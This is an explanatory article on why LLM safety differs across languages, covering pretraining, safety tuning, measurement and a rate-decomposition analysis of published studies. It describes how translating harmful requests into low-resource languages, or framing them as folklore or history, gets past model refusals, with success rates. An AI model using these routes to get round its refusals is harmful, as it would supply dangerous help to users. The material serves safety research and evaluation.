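# Why AI safety differs between languages: separating pretraining data, capability and safety tuning

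## How models learn to refuse, and why languages differ

A large language model is a program that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a bomb or a fraud. The training works unevenly across languages, and a model will often refuse a request in English but answer the same request in Zulu or Bengali. The safety gap is the difference in a stated safety measure between a given language and a reference language, usually English, on matched prompts. Researchers have measured this gap in many models, but they agree much less about its cause. The main proposed causes are a shortage of text in the language, the model's weaker general ability in it, and safety training that left the language out.

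### Pretraining and safety tuning

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). In the process, the model learns grammar, facts and a working knowledge of dozens of languages. It also becomes able to write a convincing phishing email, and nothing in pretraining teaches it to refuse a request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the point in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting a web page is a different goal from helping a user safely.

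Their paper, from OpenAI, also describes what comes next. In the supervised step, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked rival answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to score an answer roughly as a contractor would. In the last step, GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts while an algorithm adjusted it towards answers that scored well. The last two steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback.

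Safety tuning applies the same methods to harmful requests. The written examples show the model declining, the rankings place a refusal above a harmful answer, and training with the reward model teaches the model that preference. Developers also employ people to attack the model before release, which is called red-teaming, and use the successful attacks to fix its weaknesses.

Some details of safety training have changed since 2022. For GPT-5, OpenAI adopted an approach it calls safe-completions, which is based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user's intent is good or bad. A safe reply may be a partial answer, so counting refusals misses some safe behaviour. The order of the training stages has stayed the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text from other models, followed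 by further training to align the model's behaviour with the company's stated values.

English dominates both stages, but its share is hard to establish. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but its description of the training data doesn't give any language's share, and this omission is common. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, therefore estimated the shares by having each model generate 100,000 stretches of text without a prompt and running a language detector over the results. Their method assumes that unprompted output mirrors the pretraining data. English made up 92% of the text from Meta's Llama 3.1, 75% from Google's Gemma 3 and 73% from Alibaba's Qwen 3, which produced another 23% in Chinese. English makes up only 43% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a major source of pretraining data.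 Russian makes up nearly 10% of Common Crawl but only 0.4% of the text from Llama 3.1.

These figures are approximate. Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, whose makers published its language shares, and found that the estimated and published rankings agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). That supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages. Ouyang and colleagues reported that over 96% of their own tuning data was English.

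### Resource levels and cross-lingual transfer

A language is low-resource if little digital text is available for training, and high-resource if there is plenty. Researchers draw the line between the two in different places. Many papers use the classification from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. It uses the number of Wikipedia pages as a proxy for raw text, and the number of entries in two research catalogues as a proxy for labelled data. Labelled data is text to which people have added translations, correct answers or other annotation.

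| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages, and these have almost no training data. A language can have many speakers and still rank low on such a scale.

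Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a simpler rule in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They count a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%, and medium-resource if it falls in between. They classify Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, as low-resource, while Joshi and colleagues put it in class 3, alongside Indonesian and Hebrew. Which languages a finding about "low-resource languages" covers therefore depends on the classification used.

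A model doesn't have to learn everything afresh in each language, because what it learns in one can carry over to another. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and it makes scarce text matter less than it otherwise would. Takase and Honda's figures suggest that the effect can be strong. They estimate that all the languages outside Common Crawl's top ten together supplied about 1% of Qwen 3's pretraining data. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 nevertheless solved 89% of a set of school mathematics problems in Thai and 74% in Swahili, against 96% in English. One per cent of a modern training set is still a lot of text (the Japanese in Llama 3.1's training data, 1.8% of the total, comes to an estimated 274 billion tokens), but it's unlikely that the model learned its arithmetic from Swahili text.

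Tuning carries over between languages too, at least in part. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in the tuning data. Refusal also carries over only partly, and how much differs by language. English safety data therefore makes a model safer in an untuned language than pretraining alone would, but not as safe as it is in English.

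### The findings of 2023

Two papers in October 2023 made the problem widely known. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) sent GPT-4 the same 520 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into twelve other languages, and had people label the replies. In English, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests. The paper's headline figure for low-resource languages is 79%.

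That number counts a request as a failure if GPT-4 answered it in any one of four languages. The rates for the individual languages were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, which average about 35%. Better-resourced languages still had lower failure rates when counted the same way, at 22% for a mid-resource group and 11% for a high-resource group. The ranking within the low-resource group is less informative, because about two-thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were neither a refusal nor a usable answer, and a model that fails to understand a request can look safe.

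Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate their 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. They tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and the same version of GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues used. In English both models gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time.

| Unsafe-response rate | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
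| GPT-4 | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

The rate roughly triples from high-resource to low-resource languages in both models. But each group contains only three languages, and Bengali, at 28.25%, accounts for most of ChatGPT's low-resource figure. The other two, Swahili and Javanese, must average about 8%, which is below the medium-resource figure. So the volume of text in a language predicts the rate only loosely, even in the data that made the pattern well known.

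The 79% and 10% failure rates for one version of GPT-4 differ partly because the two teams counted failures differently. The 79% figure counts a prompt as a failure if any of the low-resource languages tested drew an unsafe answer. When Deng and colleagues counted this way across their three low-resource languages, their figure for GPT-4 rose from 10% to 23%. Different prompts and languages could account for much of the remaining gap.

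Both papers attribute the weakness to safety tuning. They argue that GPT-4 gave coherent harmful answers in Zulu, so its ability to understand and write had carried over to Zulu but its refusals had not. This is plausible, but GPT-4 might instead have known enough Zulu to produce an answer and too little to recognise that the request was harmful. In their abstract, Yong and colleagues attribute the weakness to unequal safety training data, but they concede among their limitations that they had shown how the safeguards fail, "not *why*", which they could hardly have established while GPT-4's training data was secret.

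### How few languages safety work covers

Later surveys leave little doubt that safety tuning and testing still favour English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at the main venues for language-processing research. English received about ten times as much attention as Chinese, the second most studied language. In 2020 the survey counted 6 English-only safety papers and 1 that dealt with any other language; in 2024 it counted 118 and 35. The survey describes this as a widening gap, which is true of the counts, but the share of papers dealing with other languages held steady at a little under a quarter in 2023 and 2024.

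The same survey looked at what developers disclose. Of 24 top-ranked models with published reports, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but the reports for only 5 mentioned safety tuning and red-teaming in several languages. Some developers may do such work without reporting it, so the true number could be higher, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

Little had changed by mid-2026. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. According to the brief, safety training rarely happens outside English, and where it does, it reaches only a handful of high-resource languages. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. *LLM Safety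 Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found African languages especially short of tests. It also found that most datasets still start as translations from English, which can distort a prompt's meaning and miss harms particular to a place.

### Why the cause matters

The languages in which models are least safe have little safety data, but they mostly lack pretraining data too, and models tend to be less capable in them. Any of these three factors could therefore explain the gap. Lemofouet and colleagues report nearly the opposite of the 2023 diagnosis: several studies point to pretraining as the main bottleneck, with safety tuning doing little good in languages that the model barely saw during pretraining.

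Where funding should go depends on whether a language lacks safety tuning or pretraining data. If safety tuning skipped the language, the remedy is to add examples in it, and relatively few are needed. The three sets of prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used total fewer than 80,000. A shortage of pretraining data is much harder to fix. Japanese made up a small share of Llama 3.1's training data, but that share still came to hundreds of billions of tokens. For most class 0 languages, nobody could collect close to that much text, because it has not been written.

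When weak capability is the problem, a developer might do better to train a stronger model than to commission translations. Takase and Honda compared models on Japanese tests and found that scores in mathematics and general knowledge rose with the total computation used in training, whatever the language of the text. Knowledge of Japanese culture rose with the computation used on Japanese text. Both relationships were loose and the tests did not measure safety, but the results suggest that some abilities in a language can improve without much new text in it.

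Deployed products often run separate filters over what goes into and comes out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether safety degrades outside English because of the model, the filters or both, and recommends testing them separately to find the right fix. A single unsafe-response rate for the whole product doesn't identify the cause. A rate of 15% in Swahili, for example, could come from weak filters, too little safety data or the model's poor grasp of the language. A developer who assumes the problem is a lack of safety data may pay for thousands of translated refusals that the model can't learn much from because it understands Swahili poorly.

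## How a safety gap is measured, and how failure to understand can hide it

A safety gap is a difference between two rates, so its size, and sometimes its sign, depends on which rate a researcher chooses. Most papers report the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. That share can be low because the model refuses, answers harmlessly or fails to understand the prompt. Failure to understand is rare in English but common in low-resource languages, where it can make an unprotected model look safe.

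### Four rates and how they fit together

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful prompts in one language. The model refuses 40, gives harmful answers to 15 and gives harmless answers to the other 45.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of all prompts that the model declines | 40% |
| Unsafe-response rate | Share of all prompts that get a harmful answer | 15% |
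| Harm rate given engagement | Share of non-refused prompts that get a harmful answer | 15 of 60, or 25% |
| Comprehension rate | Share of all prompts to which the response shows that the model understood | Depends on what the responses contain |

Papers often call the unsafe-response rate the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. It follows exactly from two of the other measures:

unsafe-response rate = (1 − refusal rate) × harm rate given engagement

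In the example, 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. Engagement means only that the model did not refuse, so even gibberish counts.

The equation also assumes that no response is both a refusal and harmful, which is not always true. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. Whether an evaluator records such a response as a refusal or as harmful depends on whether they read past the warning.

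### A model that understands nothing

A model that has never seen a word of some language might reply to every prompt in it with the same greeting, so its unsafe-response rate in that language would be zero. If the same model gives harmful answers to 20% of English prompts, the gap is −20 percentage points, and the language looks much safer than English even though nobody has made the model safe in it. If a later version learned the language and nothing else changed, it would begin to give harmful answers, and its measured safety would fall because it had become more capable.

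The comprehension rate reveals the problem, since it is also zero. The refusal rate should reveal it too, because the model refuses nothing, but that depends on how the tester detects refusals. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages, and detected refusals with a program that searched the output for phrases such as "cannot assist" and treated any output shorter than 20 words as a likely refusal. That rule would give the model with the greeting a perfect refusal rate.

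Studies differ in how they score nonsense. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) had language models label each response as either harmless or harmful, and nonsense fits "harmless" better. Vij and colleagues instead asked whether a response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. A model that answered every prompt with a greeting would score 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second. But if nonsense counts as a failure, a low score doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a useless one.

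A separate label for failed answers avoids both problems. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used one for Llama 3 8B's responses to the 315 prompts from Deng and colleagues' study. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each sorted the responses into safe, unsafe and invalid. Neither found an invalid response in English. In Swahili, GPT-4o counted 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid, and Claude counted 111, 133 and 71. Unsafe responses therefore made up 41% of all responses by GPT-4o's count and 42% by Claude's, but 59% and 55% of the valid ones. The two models nearly agreed on how many responses were unsafe. They differed mainly over how many were safe and how many were invalid, which is the distinction that the example of the imaginary model depends on.

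### Errors from translation and from judges

To compare safety between languages, a researcher needs prompts that mean the same thing in each. A poor translation can soften a request, which makes the language look safer than it is. It can also garble the request so badly that the model neither detects the harm nor produces anything useful. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation is not enough. For example, English names left in a translated prompt make it a mixture of two languages. Ideally, they would have rewritten every prompt for each culture, but they acknowledged that even then it is hard to make prompts equivalent across languages.

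Faruna's benchmark shows how writing separate prompts for each language, instead of translating them, can confound a comparison. The English prompts are blunt requests, such as for help with a killing. The prompts in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala were written directly in those languages, and many present the request as folklore, history or a scene at a royal court. Gemini refused about 90% of the English prompts and 35% to 55% of the others. Faruna considers language the dominant cause, but fictional and historical framings are a well-known way to get around refusals in English too, so this comparison can't separate the effect of framing from that of language. There were also only 14 prompts per language, too few to rank the four West African languages.

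Judges add errors of their own. Most studies have a language model label the responses, because people who can read both the language and the rubric are scarce and expensive. Suppose that the judge catches a share *s* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the true unsafe-response rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If the judge makes errors at the same rates in every language, the measured gaps shrink but the languages keep their order. If it is less accurate in some languages, it can create a gap where there is none. For example, suppose a model gives harmful answers 30% of the time in both English and another language, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers in both. If the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers in English but only 70% in the other language, the measured rates are 32% and 24.5%. The other language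 looks 7.5 points safer, although the model behaves identically in both.

Published checks on judges are harder to compare than they look. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, reports that GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 93% of responses across ten languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to label some 60,000 responses and reports agreement of about 0.64 with human reviewers on a 5% sample. That looks much worse, but 0.64 is a value of Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

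kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a human each call 90% of responses safe, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 93% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.61, so the two judges may be about equally reliable.

Automated refusal counts can also miss refusals. Faruna's search phrases are all in English, so a refusal written in Yoruba could be counted as compliance. Vij and colleagues found that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid flat refusals, which would be impolite, and a keyword search easily misses indirect ones.

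### The Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin study

The clearest evidence on comprehension comes from a study that used native speakers for scoring. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 harmful prompts in English, 100 in each of four categories: hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 from existing test sets, for instance by adding Nigerian institutions and ethnic groups, and wrote the other 228. For Yoruba, a native linguist corrected a draft from Google Translate. For Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages and has no standard spelling, a native speaker translated from scratch. The translators had instructions not to soften anything.

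The team sent each prompt once, with no preceding conversation, to six models from 2024 and 2025. Two native speakers per language judged separately whether each response was harmful, was helpful and showed understanding, and a third person settled disagreements. The published rates come from a 30% sample of the responses (2,160 in total, about 120 per model in each language). The table gives each rate in the order English / Yoruba / Pidgin.

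| Model | Refusal | Harm given engagement | Unsafe response | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 / 0.01 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.41 / 0.36 | 0.18 / 0.41 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.72 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 / 0.00 / 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.31 / 0.48 | 0.16 / 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.74 / 0.31 / 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 / 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.43 / 0.11 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.11 / 0.46 | 0.82 / 0.08 / 0.50 |
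| Qwen3 32B | 0.34 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.20 / 0.01 / 0.39 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.28 | 0.99 / 0.08 / 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 / 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.41 / 0.13 / 0.35 | 0.13 / 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.98 / 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Aya 101 | 0.05 / 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.25 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.28 / 0.52 |

Yoruba is the safest of the three languages if judged only by the unsafe-response rate, which averages 19% in Yoruba, 26% in English and 31% in Pidgin across the six models. The paper's abstract states that attack success rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. That is true of Pidgin, where it rose for four of the six models, but not of Yoruba, where it rose for two.

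The comprehension rates explain most of the apparent safety in Yoruba. Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to 1% of the Yoruba prompts and understood 8% of them. Some responses resembled those of the imaginary model. Llama 3.1 8B copied a Yoruba question back several times, and Aya 101 answered another prompt with one greeting repeated over and over. Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, shows the effect most clearly because it rarely refuses in any language. Its harmful answers amount to 88% of the prompts it understood in English, 89% in Yoruba and 92% in Pidgin. On these figures, Aya 101 is no safer in Yoruba than in English, and its unsafe-response rate falls from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba because it understands far fewer of the prompts.

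That calculation assumes that a model gives harmful answers only to prompts it has understood, which isn't always true. In Yoruba, 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were harmful, but only 8% showed understanding. Perhaps the reviewers counted a response as harmful when the model merely repeated a hateful prompt.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception among the six models. It understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts, refused 55% and gave harmful answers to 6%, so a failure to understand can't explain its low rate of harmful answers in Yoruba.

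The gap also depends on the kind of harm. In Pidgin, the six models together gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts about cultural stereotypes, compared with 26% in English. For requests for harmful instructions, the refusal rate (52%) and the unsafe-response rate (27%) were the same in both languages, so a benchmark made up only of these requests would have shown no gap.

GPT-4o mini's comprehension rates of 0.50 in English and 0.72 in Yoruba look wrong, because a model would be expected to understand English better. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers coded refusals inconsistently, since a curt refusal may not show whether a model understood the request. Gemini refused 69% of the English prompts and still scored 0.98 for comprehension, so most of its refusals must have counted as understanding. GPT-4o mini refused 47% and scored 0.50, which fits with nearly all of its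 refusals being counted as failures to understand. If so, GPT-4o mini understood about 94% of the prompts it engaged with in English, 87% in Pidgin and 73% in Yoruba, which is a much more plausible order. The two reviewers also agreed less about GPT-4o mini's English responses (kappas of 0.64 to 0.70 for harm, helpfulness and comprehension) than about most others. The study's comprehension rates are therefore most reliable where a model refused little, as nearly all of the models did in Yoruba.

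### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

A safety gap can be expressed in percentage points or as a ratio, and the choice can change which model has the larger gap. GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate rises from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, a gap of 23 points and a ratio of 2.3. For GPT-4, Deng and colleagues reported rates of 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones, a gap of under 7 points but a ratio of 2.8.

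A third scale is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate. Statisticians like it because it has no upper or lower limit, whereas a rate must stay between 0 and 1. On this scale the two gaps are almost equal, at 1.15 for GPT-4o mini and 1.11 for GPT-4. So whether one model's gap is larger than another's, or whether gaps are shrinking over time, may depend on the scale used.

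Each scale has weaknesses. Ratios become unstable when the rate in English is close to zero. Yong, Menghini and Bach found harmful answers to fewer than 1% of 520 English prompts. That is at most five answers, so one or two more would considerably change any ratio to English. Log-odds are undefined when a rate is zero, as it is for three models' refusals in Yoruba. Percentage points have neither problem and translate directly into numbers of harmful answers, but they make gaps between low rates look trivial.

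Papers don't always distinguish relative from absolute differences in refusal rates. Faruna defines Refusal Centroid Drift as the proportion of English refusals lost in another language, or 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English). With refusal rates of 55% in Yoruba and 90% in English, that gives 0.39 for Yoruba, but the paper's table lists 0.35, which is the English rate minus the Yoruba rate.

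### Kitagawa's split of a difference in rates

A gap in percentage points can be split into parts that add up to the whole gap. Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for doing this in 1955, and economists later generalised it with regression. The method addresses questions such as whether one population has a higher death rate than another because its people are older or because they die more often at each age (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). It assigns part of the difference to the age make-up of the populations and the rest to the death rates within each age group. To calculate each part, it holds the other factor at the average of the two populations. It needs only the published rates, not the individual records.

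Responses to harmful prompts divide into two groups, those where the model refused and those where it engaged. The harm rate among refusals is zero, so the formula reduces to two terms:

part from refusals = average harm rate given engagement × change in the share of prompts engaged with

part from answers = average share of prompts engaged with × change in the harm rate given engagement

*Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, applies the same formula to earnings. In 1980, mean earnings were $13,704 for all white men in the United States and $7,847 for all Black men. Each mean is the share of men who earned anything multiplied by the average earnings among those who did. The formula attributes 25% of the $5,857 difference to the first factor and 75% to the second.

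GPT-4o mini engaged with a 0.53 share of prompts in English and 0.99 in Yoruba. Among the prompts it engaged with, the harm rate rose from 0.34 to 0.41. Fewer refusals contributed 0.375 × 0.46 = 0.17 to the gap, which is the average harm rate multiplied by the rise in engagement. More harmful answers contributed 0.76 × 0.07 = 0.05, which is the average engagement multiplied by the rise in the harm rate. Allowing for rounding, these add up to the total gap of 0.23, so about three-quarters of it comes from fewer refusals.

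Llama 3.1 8B has a gap of the same size in the opposite direction. In Yoruba, the share of prompts it engaged with rose from 0.79 to 1.00, while the harm rate given engagement fell from 0.43 to 0.11. The change in refusals contributes 0.27 × 0.21 = +0.06 to the gap, and the change in answers contributes 0.895 × −0.32 = −0.29. The model looks 23 points safer in Yoruba, even though it no longer refused any prompts and understood only 8% of them.

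The same calculation for the English-to-Yoruba gap in all six models gives:

| Model | Gap | Part from refusals | Part from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.23 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.23 | +0.06 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.11 |
| Aya 101 | −0.35 | +0.02 | −0.37 |

All six models refused less often in Yoruba than in English, so the part of the gap that comes from refusals is positive in every row. Models that often gave harmful answers instead of refusing look less safe in Yoruba, while those that produced mostly nonsense look safer.

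Two gaps of the same size can also be made up differently. Llama 3.3 70B has a gap of +0.15 in both Pidgin and Yoruba. In Pidgin, it refused nearly as often as in English, and 0.14 of the gap comes from more harmful answers. In Yoruba, most of the gap comes from fewer refusals.

The size of each part depends on the decision to use averages. Llama 3.1 8B's lost refusals contribute 0.06 to the gap using the average of the two harm rates, 0.21 × 0.43 = 0.09 using the English rate alone, and 0.21 × 0.11 = 0.02 using the Yoruba rate alone. Kitagawa argued for averages because both factors usually change together, so neither population is the natural standard. Some researchers use one population as the standard for both parts and report the remainder as a third part, the interaction, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) does. With English as the standard,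 Llama 3.1 8B's gap consists of +0.09 from refusals, −0.25 from answers and −0.07 from the interaction. The choice hardly matters for GPT-4o mini, whose lost refusals contribute between 0.16 and 0.19 whichever language sets the harm rate.

Sampling error matters more for the smaller numbers. With about 120 responses per model and language, a gap near 0.2 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. GPT-4o mini's gap of +0.23 is too large for sampling error alone to be a likely explanation, and so is the 0.17 of it that comes from refusals. The 0.05 that comes from answers could be due to sampling error, because the English harm rate used to calculate it is based on only about 64 responses.

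A subtler problem with the harm rate given engagement is that it covers different prompts in each language. GPT-4o mini engaged with about half of the prompts in English and nearly all of them in Yoruba. If it refused the most dangerous requests in English, as safety tuning intends, the remaining prompts were milder, and the English harm rate is low partly for that reason. The sociologists Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, call this effect selection and give it a separate term. Suppose that GPT-4o mini, made to answer every prompt in English, would have given harmful answers to 41% of them, the same rate as in Yoruba. Then 0.19 of the gap would come from refusing less often, 0.04 from English refusals having targeted the more dangerous prompts, and none from answers becoming more harmful. Nobody can check this from the published rates, because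 they don't show what the model would have written if it hadn't refused.

Kitagawa's split shows how much of a gap comes from lost refusals and how much from changes in the answers, but not what caused either. Das Gupta warns that the parts "do not necessarily imply any causal relationships", and Yu and Elwert make the same point about the whole family of methods. Lost refusals aren't always due to missing safety tuning, and changes in the answers aren't always due to weak capability. A model can't recognise a request as harmful if it can't read it, so Llama 3.1 8B could have lost its refusals in Yoruba through poor comprehension alone. GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1% of them, which fits a lack of safety tuning in Yoruba better than poor comprehension. But, like GPT-4 in Zulu, it may have known enough of the language to answer and too little to recognise the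 requests as harmful.

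## Three candidate causes: pretraining data, capability and safety-tuning coverage

To blame a safety gap on missing safety tuning is to claim that the gap would be smaller if the tuning had covered the language. The other two explanations make the same kind of claim, also about a model that nobody has built. Each one comes down to a question about changing one thing and leaving the rest alone:

| Component | What would the gap be if... |
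|---|---|
| Pretraining data | the model had learned from as much text in this language as in English? |
| Capability | the model handled harmless tasks in this language as well as in English? |
| Safety-tuning coverage | the developer had done as much safety tuning in this language as in English? |

A component's contribution is the amount by which the gap would shrink. If the change would widen the gap, the contribution is negative.

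These questions are about changing the training while keeping the language the same. Health researchers study differences between groups of people in the same way. *Path-specific causal decomposition analysis with multiple correlated mediator variables* (2023) calls the approach "mediator equalization". It means giving one group the other's distribution of some factor, leaving everyone in their own group, and seeing how far the gap in health narrows. The alternative is to ask how people would fare if they belonged to a different group, which *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) describes as often nonsensical. Likewise, it's unclear what it would mean for Yoruba to be English, but a developer could train a model on more Yoruba. Yu and Elwert point out that splitting a gap this way can also guide future interventions.

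English made up over 96% of the tuning data for Ouyang and colleagues, and two languages can't both have that share. Equal coverage therefore has to mean giving another language the same amount of tuning as English, in addition to the existing English tuning. In the question about data, "leaving the rest alone" can't include capability, because more text in a language also makes the model more capable in it, and without that effect the extra text would have almost no way to affect safety.

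### How data acts through capability

Pretraining on text in a language makes the model more capable in that language, and capability affects safety in two opposite ways. A model that reads Zulu well is more likely to detect a harmful request in Zulu, but also more likely to write harmful instructions that work. Safety tuning works only when the model can represent what makes the request harmful.

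*All Languages Matter* (2023), which tested four models on a multilingual safety benchmark, shows why recognising harm takes capability. Across languages, the hardest category for ChatGPT was "commonsense safety", in which the text isn't openly violent and the reader has to infer that someone could get hurt. A request might involve two household cleaners that are dangerous only when mixed. ChatGPT did much better on this category in English than in other languages, which suggests that the background knowledge had not fully carried over, and refusal training can't make up for knowledge the model fails to apply.

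*The Language Barrier* (2024) provides similar evidence about tuning by training a model on translations of the same safety dataset. Training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, while training in low-resource languages reduced them little or not at all.

Capability is therefore a mediator, one of the routes by which data affects safety and probably the main one, so the contributions of data and capability can't simply be added. Suppose that more text would close 20 points of a gap by making the model more capable. Raising capability in some other way might close the same 20 points, and an analyst who added the two effects would count those points twice. For the same reason, a regression that controls for capability will hide much of the effect of data. But capability also comes from cross-lingual transfer and the model's size, not only from text in the language.

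Languages with little text also tend to have little safety data, probably because developers have commercial reasons to collect both for widely used languages. The amounts of text and safety data can therefore be correlated even if neither causes the other.

### Proxies and what they miss

Researchers can seldom observe any of the three components directly, so they use substitutes.

| Proxy | Stands for | What it misses |
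|---|---|---|
| Share of training tokens | Pretraining data | Tokens carry less content in some languages |
| Resource tier | Pretraining data | What a particular model's training set contained |
| Score on harmless benchmarks | Capability | The ability to recognise harm |
| Tokens per word | How well the tokenizer suits the language | Some languages pack more meaning into a word |
| Number of safety examples | Safety-tuning coverage | Their quality, and refusals that carry over from other languages |

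Each language's share of training tokens would be the most direct measure of data, but developers rarely publish it. European rules now require a public summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum it must contain. The template has a field for the data's linguistic characteristics, which OpenAI filled for GPT-6 Astra with one sentence that describes the data as multilingual with "strong English coverage" and gives no percentages. Many summaries are hard to find or don't exist. *Enforcement day is here!*, by the Irish research group AIAL, assessed 39 summaries and counted another 20 as missing.

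Even a published token share could mislead, because some languages need more tokens than others to express the same content. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that computers store an English letter as one byte, an Arabic letter as two and a Chinese character as three. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, what a reader sees as one written unit may consist of several three-byte characters. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging byte sequences that often occur together, which favours languages with plenty of text in the Latin alphabet and breaks text in many others into short fragments. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, a billion tokens of that language contain only a third as much content as a billion tokens of English. Shani and colleagues find that differences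 in general performance often shrink once researchers correct for this.

Resource tiers are easier to obtain, but they differ between classifications, and they describe how much text exists in a language rather than how much of it a given model was trained on. *Minionese*, a benchmark of jailbreak prompts in 18 languages, uses four tiers and reports a sharp change in safety between the second and third in every model tested. That may be a real threshold, but data may not be its only cause.

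Capability scores usually come from harmless tasks such as school mathematics or reading comprehension. A model might do well on these in Swahili and still miss the slang in a request for drugs.

The number of safety examples is a poor measure of their quality. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 translated examples, filtered for quality, worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also describe a method that improves safety in several languages at once without any model answers written in those languages, so counting examples would put their coverage at zero.

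### Three hard cases

If a language has as much pretraining text as English but no safety-tuning data, the data component of the safety gap is zero by definition, because there is no difference in text to remove. If the model is also equally capable in both languages, the gap comes from safety-tuning coverage, and any refusals that carry over from English make it smaller.

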